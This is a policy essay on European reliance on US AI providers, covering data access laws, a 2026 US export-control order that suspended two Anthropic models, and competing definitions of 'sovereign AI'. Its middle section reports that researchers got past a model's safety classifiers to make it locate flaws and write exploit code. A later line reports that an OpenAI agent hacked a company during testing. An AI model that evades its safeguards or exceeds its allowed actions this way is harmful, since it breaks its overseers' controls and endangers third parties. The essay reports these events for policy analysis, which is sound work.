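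The hospital must still trust the chip's designer, which is usually American, and someone has to check that the approved software doesn't copy notes elsewhere. Physical access to the server is another weakness. In October 2025, academic researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. They had to attach the equipment to the server, which would be difficult for a stranger but not for the data centre's operator.

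Under a **zero-retention** agreement, the provider deletes the note and the letter as soon as it has sent the reply. An investigator who arrives a month later with a warrant gets billing and connection records but no patient notes. In 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had erased. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. Such agreements usually have exceptions for legal obligations, and they can't stop the provider from capturing future notes if a valid order requires it. The hospital would also lose features that depend on storage, such as memory.

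If the hospital runs a **local model**, meaning an open-weight model on its own machines, no US company receives the notes or can hand them over. But the hospital then has to secure the system itself, and a poorly secured server may threaten patients' privacy more than a US warrant does. If the hospital instead runs the model on rented Azure machines in Paris, a US company operates the hardware.

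A local model gives patient notes the strongest legal protection. A hospital that can't run one would do best to combine confidential computing, which protects the text while the model processes it, with zero retention, which leaves little to find afterwards. European storage and customer-held keys are worth having, but they do not rule out access by US authorities.

### How often authorities ask

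Providers' published figures suggest that US criminal investigators rarely obtain European organisations' files. Amazon Web Services said in 2025 that it had given the US government no business or government content stored outside the United States since it began counting in 2020. OpenAI reported dozens of government requests for user data in each half of 2024, although AI use has grown enormously since then.

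The figures are less informative about intelligence demands. US law lets companies report FISA demands only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and after a delay. One directive can also cover many accounts. The official count of targets is more useful, but it doesn't show how many of them used an AI service. A hospital is an unlikely target, but a trade ministry preparing for talks with Washington is more plausible, because FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information related to the conduct of US foreign affairs.

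European governments can also compel companies to hand over data. An EU regulation on electronic evidence, adopted in 2023 and applying from 18 August 2026, lets judicial authorities in one member state order a provider in another to produce data, normally within ten days, regardless of where the provider stores it. Its cross-border reach closely resembles that of the CLOUD Act.

Some European states may have gone further than EU law allows. In 2022, Belgium passed a law on retaining identification data and communications metadata, such as who contacted whom and from where. The law does not cover AI prompts. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, proposed that the judges find several of the law's rules contrary to EU law because those rules interfere with privacy more than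 necessary. He would still let states require general retention of such data under strict technical conditions.

If the Lyon hospital replaces its American provider with a French one, French investigators can still demand the hospital's patient notes. But the patients can challenge those demands in French and European courts, under laws made by parliaments they help elect.

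## Can Washington switch off a model abroad?

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic cut off users of Claude Fable 5 worldwide for almost three weeks. A hospital would notice a cutoff like this within minutes, though it may never learn that an American agency has read its files.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the public and refused much cyber security work. Mythos 5 had fewer limits and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

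Fable relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic tuned them to block many harmless requests too, so that anyone who got slightly past them would still find little of use to an attacker. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to help catch misuse, which ruled out the zero-retention agreement that a cautious hospital might want.

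Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past the classifiers. They got Fable to point out several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The requirement covered people abroad, foreign students in the US and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

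The order would have let Americans keep using both models, but Anthropic ran a shared service and could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Some Glasswing partners also kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

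Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and the company had refused. On this account, the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort against a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave users something like a working cyber weapon.

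Anthropic disputed most of this. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known. It later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

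The company ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the results. But if the results are right, this jailbreak gave a Chinese intelligence officer nothing that a Chinese model couldn't already provide. The government could still reply that on 12 June it didn't know what else the technique might unlock.

Anthropic also objected that a rule allowing a recall over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost every release, because no lab knows how to make a model that nobody can trick. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay that same month. He wanted a process set out in law, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions.

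Talks began at once, and Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let the company restore access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). He removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

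In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future ones. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered officials computing power for government research and earlier access to its most capable future models. So the dispute left the US government with more influence over the company's next models.

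### Foreign partners and Mythos 5

Foreign organisations still lacked the access they had expected after the controls ended. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the roughly 50 already in the programme. When Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations, and said it was still working with the government on access for the others.

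The European Union was among those waiting. On 1 July, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI hardware. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls, so that the controls aren't "something that gets imposed".

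ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, which would be around the time of the June release. By September the company had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Most of the wait came after the controls had ended, and it is unclear how much of it was due to Washington, Anthropic or the negotiations with Brussels. A three-month wait is a serious handicap for an agency that has to find flaws before attackers do.

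### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for something the company could previously export freely. The letter takes effect on arrival, without public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

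*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get the item.

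That second ground fits the order badly, because the regulation names countries such as China and Russia, while the order treated a Danish hospital the same as the Russian army. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but the firm knows of no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, also questioned whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that the act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences,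 but BIS can impose a licence requirement without them by sending an "is informed" letter.

The order also reached foreigners in the United States, through the "deemed export" rule. The rule applies when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, a term that excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. If a company in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China. If using a model counts as receiving its technology, Anthropic would likewise be exporting to Germany when a German student in Boston uses Fable.

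### Does a hosted model release technology to its users?

Users of hosted Fable receive the model's answers, but not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to call this exchange a release of the model's technology.

BIS's own past statements support that view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had it.

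One of the government's two plausible answers relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, gaining part of the technology without access to the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Experts can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs. If that slow and difficult process doesn't turn a program into a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

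The other argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein points out that some answers could fit this definition, such as instructions for building a tool for cyberattacks. This seems to be the government's best argument, because users do receive the answers. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole without saying which controlled items their answers might help someone build. To defend a ban that also stopped doctors from using the models to draft discharge letters, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

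A control on the weights would be easier to justify, since they are the technology itself. President Biden's administration put the weights of some models on the control list in January 2025, though the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule a few months later. But a control on weights would mainly affect the foreign engineers who work with them inside the labs, including some of the people who would have to fix a jailbreak. It would not affect a customer in Lyon who never receives the weights.

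The critics have the better reading of the rules, but no court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The legal doubts give foreign customers little protection, because a lab facing criminal penalties will cut off their service before it disputes the order.

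Congress may remove the doubts by giving the government clearer powers. The Senate could pass the remote access bill. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company during testing (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). Lieu had also signed the June letter that questioned the legal basis of the Anthropic order, but a legislator can want the government to have a kill switch and still object when it improvises one.

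### Sanctions, selective release and company bans

Customers abroad can lose American services, or never get them, in other ways. The best-known case involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies generally may not provide services to people under such sanctions. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

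Many European politicians took this as proof that Microsoft had cut off an international court on Washington's orders. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his mailbox while his colleagues kept theirs. He lost it because of American sanctions, but Microsoft's statement doesn't make clear whether the company or the court disconnected the account.

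Unlike the June order, sanctions usually name particular people, organisations or sectors. A French hospital therefore has little reason to expect them, but a court, a bank with Iranian customers or a politician in dispute with Washington may have more. Sanctions also have a clearer legal basis than the June order for cutting off online services, because US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But unlike export controls, most sanctions rest on a law that protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a lawyer could argue that a model's answers qualify.

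Selective release withholds a new model from some customers without taking away anything they already have. In April, for example, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its first Glasswing partners. By early June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. A bank outside the group kept its existing tools, but it might have been running software in which a bank inside the group had already found a flaw. Keeping a second supplier doesn't help much, because other suppliers may not have an equally good model.

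Anthropic made that choice itself, although it worked with the US government on the later expansion. By 26 June the government was also deciding who got access, approving the organisations that could have Mythos 5 back and the first companies to get GPT-5.6. For a foreign company left off both lists, it made little difference whether the government or the developer had drawn them up.

Labs also choose to block whole regions themselves. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, about two weeks after warning developers there. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other places it doesn't supply, even if those companies operate elsewhere. When Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that can process images in 2024, its licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta said this was because EU regulation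 was unpredictable. Suing the US government would not have helped anyone affected by these bans, because no government had ordered them.

### What one short cut-off proves

The June order is weak evidence for the claim, made by some European critics, that it is unsafe to depend on American models at all. It lasted under three weeks, and a single order can't show how often such orders will come or how long the next one might last. The damage was also limited, because Fable had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had built important work around it, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8.

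The order showed that Washington is willing to cut off a hosted model and that this can be done quickly. The US government used export controls, the lab obeyed within hours, and allies got no exemption. A longer order, or one against a model that customers had relied on for a year, would need no new legal theory or technology.

Whether it is unsafe to rely on a US model therefore depends mostly on what work would stop without it. A ministry that uses a model to summarise submissions could go back to having staff read them for three weeks. A hospital that had cut its night staff because a model sorts incoming test results could not wait that long. Even a short interruption can cause trouble for a customer whose software always switches to the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig singles out such customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*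 (2026) and warns that a replacement model may need new checks against a company's policies and contracts before staff can use it.

Defenders of American providers can reasonably reply that the order hurt Americans too, that the government reversed it quickly, and that it was about safety. Each point is partly right.

Americans lost both models too, because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. American complaints probably helped to end the order. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider checking the nationality of people who use their AI tools. If the labs learn to do this well, the government could cut off foreigners next time without inconveniencing American voters or businesses, and would have less reason to restore access quickly. American organisations regained access first in June, which also suggests that foreigners could be cut off separately.

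The reversal was fast, but it came out of private talks between an American company and American officials. No court ordered it, and foreign customers took no part. Kessler later told Congress that labs now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Foreign customers have no right to insist that the next dispute end as quickly.

The point about safety is the strongest. The jailbreak was real, the restrictions applied to a new model with unusual hacking abilities, and they ended after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Rozenshtein raises the possibility that the order continued the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it, and officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But the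 delay to GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that the administration was also worried about powerful new models from a company it liked better.

Washington's motive affects which models customers could lose. If officials are mainly worried about hacking, the next order will probably target a newly released model, and a hospital could avoid most of the risk by staying one version behind. If they want leverage over a foreign government, they could target whichever model that government uses most. The evidence so far suggests hacking is the more likely motive, so current fears of a general shut-off are based more on what Washington could do than on what it has done.

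### An illustrative choice of backup

Suppose a European ministry relies on one American lab and wants a backup. It can pay a second American lab, or a local company that runs a slightly weaker model on its own servers in Europe. The numbers that follow are invented.

Each year, each American lab has a 5% chance of a long failure of its own, such as a bankruptcy or a contract dispute. The local company is smaller and less reliable, so its chance is 10%. These failures are independent. There is also some chance that the US government orders both American labs to stop serving the ministry's country. For simplicity, any two failures in the same year count as simultaneous.

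If the chance of such an order is 2% a year, the ministry loses both American labs to it in 2% of years. In the other 98%, it loses both only if they fail independently, which has a 0.25% chance (5% × 5%). The total is about 2.2%. With the local backup, the main supplier fails in 6.9% of years, from an order or from its own troubles, and the backup fails in a tenth of those, so the ministry loses both in about 0.7% of years.

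| Yearly chance of a US order covering both labs | Ministry loses everything, American backup | Ministry loses everything, local backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| 0.3% | 0.55% | 0.53% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |

If the ministry could rule out an order, it should choose the second American lab, which fails half as often as the local company. But the local company becomes the safer choice once the chance of an order reaches about 0.3% a year, or roughly once in 350 years. A second American lab is a good backup when the first has problems of its own, but it offers little protection against anything that stops both at once, so even a small risk of an order covering both outweighs a large difference in reliability.

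Different numbers would move the crossing point, and a ministry might accept a little more risk for a better model. The local company also has to be independent in practice. If it forwards the ministry's requests to an American model or rents its servers from Microsoft, the same order could stop it too.

The actual events of June were milder than the example. The order named one company, and a customer with an OpenAI contract could have switched to GPT-5.5 that evening. Even a customer with no second supplier could have used Opus 4.8 if its software had been set up to fall back on an older model. Setting up that fallback costs almost nothing, so a ministry should do it before paying for any backup.

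## What makes an AI system sovereign

People use the term "sovereign AI" for national data centres, Arabic chatbots and a cloud service that Amazon sells in Europe, which have little in common. Few would use it for a ministry that owned none of its AI technology but had a tested fallback, even though that ministry could have kept working through the June cut-off. The term is more useful if it refers to the powers that a state, or one of its institutions, has over a particular system.

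### Four powers

Four powers would settle most of the fears about American AI:

1. keeping the system running when the supplier or its government wants to stop it
2. deciding who sees the data that goes into it
3. inspecting the system and changing it
4. replacing the supplier

A ministry has one of these powers only if it can use that power over someone's objection. A contract that guarantees service lets the ministry sue for damages if the service stops, but doesn't let it restore the service. Powers can also run out. A hospital that holds a model's weights might manage well for a year without updates, but find after three years that the model has no information about newer drugs. The power may also belong to someone other than the user, such as the company that operates the servers.

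Buyers easily overlook the third power because they notice they lack it only when a model's answers seem wrong. A ministry that has the weights can test the model as often as it likes and train it further on its own texts, but it would also need the training data to trace a slant in the model's answers to its origin.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) makes a related distinction between legal and operational sovereignty. Legal sovereignty is formal control over data, models and intellectual property. Operational sovereignty is the practical ability to run the system, which requires chips, networks and electricity, so a government that owns a model may still be unable to run it.

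### What people mistake for sovereignty

Data localisation means keeping data inside a country's borders. An American lab that processed and stored a German ministry's requests only in Frankfurt would still have to obey American warrants and orders to cut off service.

Domestic ownership can also hide dependence on a foreign developer. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic-language model in September 2026. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built it. Saudi Arabia owns Humain, but the company will need MiniMax for every improvement unless it has the model's weights and staff who can train them further.

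An open model lets its users choose where it runs, but they gain control over the service only if they use that freedom. K2 Horizon is a family of fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI (2026) lists Amazon Web Services among the companies that host it. A town council that uses K2 Horizon through Amazon's servers lets an American company decide whether the service runs and who can read the requests. The council could move the same model to another host, which it could not do with Claude, but until then it depends on Amazon much as any other Amazon customer does.

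A country could make its own chips, run its own cloud and have a single national AI company, and still lack these powers if that company keeps its weights secret. The government could give the company orders, which it can't do with OpenAI. But if the company went bankrupt or its engineers left, the ministries that depend on it would have no weights and no other domestic supplier.

### Published definitions

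Governments define sovereign AI differently partly because they want to protect different things. Gordon finds that Europeans mostly mean keeping personal data at home, that governments in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry, and that smaller economies fear a foreign supplier will cut them off. The word "sovereignty" was also ambiguous long before AI. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) applies four older senses of state sovereignty to AI policy: control over what crosses the border, authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. For example, a US warrant for a French hospital's files violates freedom from outside authority, and a ministry's inability to examine its own model limits its authority at home.

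According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the World Economic Forum defines sovereign AI as building up a country's own AI so that it depends less on foreign technology. This definition focuses on where technology comes from, which suits a government that wants jobs and expertise. It is less useful to a government worried about losing access to AI, because a country can develop plenty of domestic capability and still run its tax office on a model that someone else can switch off.

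Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, according to the IT services company UST. A country can meet that definition with a data center full of Nvidia chips. The definition suits Nvidia's business, because Nvidia sells more chips if every country builds its own data centers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* (2026) instead defines sovereignty as "the capacity to choose – and, if necessary, reconfigure – one's dependencies". Gordon similarly suggests that sovereignty may be "less about control and more about choice". Under this definition, a small country that buys everything abroad could be sovereign if it can change suppliers when it needs to, whereas under the World Economic Forum's definition it would have made almost no progress toward sovereignty.

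The choice definition is the better guide for a country that fears a cut-off, but it fully covers only one of the four powers. A customer may be able to choose among ten models but unable to inspect any of them or stop their suppliers from disclosing its data. Having many options can also make a customer seem more independent than it is. SAP, the German business software company, offers more than 70 models in its Joule Studio, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026). A client can switch between these models in an afternoon, but it still depends on SAP for access to them.

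*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives the definition closest to the four powers. It defines AI sovereignty as the capability to govern strategically important AI systems in line with national law, with enough practical autonomy over data, computing, safety controls and model adaptation. The definition builds on four "pillars" (data, compute, models and norms) that Singh and Sengupta proposed in *Sovereign AI* (2025). The pillars are things to control, and they are useful for planning a budget. But "compute" could mean a data centre on national soil, a nationally owned company or a stock of chips, and only some of these would keep a model running during a dispute. Asking what a government can do, and for how long, gets a more definite answer.

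### European clouds with American technology

American hyperscalers now sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe in two main forms. In the first, the American company remains the owner. One example is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which UST reports has been generally available since January 2026. It remains under US jurisdiction because Amazon owns it. Amazon can still run or stop the service, and the customer's control over its data depends on encryption and on how much power the parent company has over its European business.

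In the second form, a European company operates American technology. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence and electronics group Thales, runs Google Cloud technology. In April 2026 a consortium that uses S3NS won one of four European Commission contracts for sovereign cloud services, together worth up to €180 million (Edelman and Lascano Tribin, 2026, *Europe wants more than promises from American tech*). The other three winners built their services around European technology, and the Commission gave them a higher sovereignty rating.

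The lower rating seems right. S3NS decides who may enter the data centre and who may read the data on its machines, so a US order to Google would produce little data as long as Google's staff have no access. If Washington barred Google from dealing with S3NS, the servers would keep running at first, but S3NS would stop receiving new software, including security fixes that a cloud handling government files can't safely go without for long. S3NS can therefore keep the service running for a limited time, but Google controls most changes to it. Customers can move to another provider, while S3NS could replace Google only by rebuilding its service.

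The cloud is also only one layer of an AI system. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on S3NS has the weights and can train them further or move them to another host. If it used a closed American model there, it would depend on two American suppliers, one for the cloud technology and one for the model.

### OpenAI models for German public bodies

In September 2025 OpenAI and SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for governments, public administrations and research institutions. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is to run it in Germany on Microsoft Azure technology, with 4,000 graphics processors. The companies planned to launch it in 2026 and want it to help millions of public employees with tasks such as managing records.

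Running the service on Azure may not be enough to bring it within reach of the US CLOUD Act, although The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* objected that it is. Delos is a German company, and a warrant to Microsoft or OpenAI would produce the requests only if the company that received it could access them. But SAP does a lot of business in the United States, so an American court might try to order SAP directly to hand them over.

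The risk of a cut-off is harder to assess because the companies did not say in their announcement where OpenAI's weights would be. If Delos has them on its own machines, the model could keep running after an American order, at least until a licence or a technical lock stopped it. If Delos passes requests to OpenAI's servers, the service would fail as quickly as Claude Fable 5 did. A public body cannot tell which applies from the product's name or its German data centre, so it should have the answer in writing before it signs.

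OpenAI would keep the power to inspect and change the model in either case. German officials could adjust its instructions and connect it to their files, but they couldn't examine its weights or retrain it without OpenAI's consent.

Germany's ability to replace OpenAI depends on having an alternative ready. Mistral is the obvious candidate, and SAP could work with it too. But the German government told the Bundestag that it has no binding framework agreement with the two companies, only a November 2025 letter of intent to explore closer cooperation (Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026)).

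### A Mistral model on Nvidia chips

Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. A French ministry that downloads one and runs it on its own Nvidia chips can keep using it without Mistral's help, and its requests stay on its own computers. The ministry can retrain the model, but it can't inspect the training texts, which Mistral does not release. If Mistral's next model disappoints, the ministry can switch to another developer's.

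The dependence on the United States is in the hardware. After an export ban, the ministry would have time to look for another chip supplier but would not find one easily. CSET describes France as supporting young chip designers such as VSORA and Neurxcore while it works with Nvidia and AMD. A buyer that switches from Nvidia to AMD still relies on a supplier under US jurisdiction.

If the ministry uses Mistral's hosted service instead, it gives up most of these powers. But Mistral is subject to French law, so a French ministry has a legal remedy that it lacks against an American lab. A Danish ministry would still rely on a foreign supplier, though one that is also subject to EU law. Mistral is building large data centres with Nvidia and European partners, so it will rely less on American clouds but will need more American chips.

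### From Qwen to K2 Horizon

The United Arab Emirates has a national model family whose development is publicly documented in unusual detail. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Think in September 2025. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers took Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, and trained it on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and science. They then rewarded it for answers that passed an automatic check, and ran the finished model on processors from the American company Cerebras.

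Critics could fairly object to calling this a national model, but Alibaba could not switch it off or see what users typed. The institute had the weights and was free to change them. But it did not know what data the base model was trained on, and it had no assurance that Alibaba would keep publishing new models for it to build on.

The institute removed that dependence within months. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) announced a larger version built on the institute's own base model, K2-V2, and called it "fully sovereign". It also said the model used only data the institute had curated, though the institute had not written all of it. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the training text included about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a small Mistral model had generated from the institute's documents. For later training, the institute took some science questions from Nvidia's Nemotron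 dataset.

This borrowing doesn't take away any of the four powers. Mistral can't withdraw text that its model has already written. K2 Think may have learned mistakes from the French model, but the institute published the training data, so anyone can search it for them.

K2 Horizon, the latest generation, came out on 3 September 2026 with six models, the smallest compact enough for a watch and the largest with 375 billion parameters. The institute trained all six from scratch, though three copy the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, such as the number of layers. The university announced that the release included training data, but Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted a day later that the data were missing, so the claim to be fully open was premature. It was well supported by November, when *K2-Horizon* (2026) listed 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 saved copies of the models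 from different stages of training.

The models are also good enough to use. In the institute's comparison with four open-weight models of about the same age, the largest came first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step computer work, but did worse on expert-level science.

American companies still supply much of the underlying infrastructure. The institute trained K2 Horizon on Nvidia H200 processors and copied saved versions of the model to Amazon's storage service. Amazon's role matters little now that the weights are public, but the processors still matter because the institute will need new ones for its next models. Some of its researchers work in Silicon Valley, where they have to follow US export rules.

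A ministry in Berlin can download K2 Horizon and have nearly as much control over it as the government in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's advantage is its control over the next version, because its own institute decides what that model will learn and whether to publish it.

| System | Keep it running | Decide who sees the data | Inspect and change it | Replace the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Customer in part, through encryption | Amazon | Customer, by moving |
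| S3NS on Google technology | S3NS, until it needs updates | Customer and S3NS | Mostly Google | Customer, by moving |
| OpenAI for Germany | Delos if it has the weights; otherwise OpenAI | Customer and Delos, if the US firms have no access | OpenAI | Customer, once another model is ready |
| Downloaded Mistral model on the user's Nvidia chips | User, until the chips need replacing | User | User, except for the training data | User for the model; few options for chips |
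| K2 Horizon on the user's Nvidia chips | User, until the chips need replacing | User | User | User for the model; few options for chips |

### American replies to distrust

American companies now use sovereignty as a selling point because foreign buyers are nervous. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme coordinated with the US government that offered to help other governments build data centres at home and to provide a version of ChatGPT for their citizens. A partner country gains computing capacity on its own soil and perhaps a local operator, as in the German project, but OpenAI still controls its models and when new versions appear, and it remains subject to US law. If the country owned the building and the chips, it could keep using the data centre for other models after the partnership ended.

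Microsoft has made more specific promises. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company would challenge any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, in court if necessary. Edelman and Lascano Tribin, who advise technology companies at the public relations firm Edelman, report that Microsoft has since written this commitment into contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. If Microsoft lost in court, European partners would help keep services running, and it stores backup copies of its code in Switzerland for that purpose.

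These contracts give customers a new right, but a provider that promises to sue may still suspend the service during the lawsuit. Anthropic disputed the June order but obeyed it within hours. The Swiss copies would help more than a promise to sue, provided the partners had the staff and machines to use them. But US export rules can apply to American software abroad, so a partner that used the code against the US government's wishes might face US penalties. Microsoft's cloud code also would not include the weights of the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through Azure.

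The US government also has a plan to export complete AI systems, from the chips and data centres to the models and applications, according to CSET's description of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to put these packages together, and required the packages to comply with US export controls. CSET's 2026 account names no country that has bought one.

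A buyer would quickly get a working system from suppliers who had already made the parts work together. But every layer would come from companies under US jurisdiction, which is the opposite of what most governments mean by sovereignty. The Action Plan states the purpose openly: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A government with no AI industry may find this arrangement reasonable, since it might otherwise have no modern system at all.

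Chinese companies make a competing offer. Zhipu, also known as Z AI, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, with Chinese models running on the customer's premises. If the customer has its own copy of the weights, it can keep using the model after a dispute with Beijing, whereas an American provider can cut off access to a hosted service. The customer would still depend on Zhipu for new versions and would have to check the model for different biases from those in American models.

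### How much control is enough

Stanford HAI and CSET both think that most governments should aim for control in selected areas and manage their dependence in the rest. Much of their case is about cost. CSET puts the United States at 75% of the world's AI computing power and China at 15%, which leaves a tenth for everyone else. Stanford HAI thinks a limited national computing reserve could be justified for emergencies or security work, but considers a fully domestic system unnecessary and far too expensive for most countries. Pak-Sun Ting, who founded the Hong Kong company Votee AI, told Gordon that governments don't need the most powerful models, which makes an independent supply cheaper. That is surely true for tasks such as summarising submissions or sorting letters.

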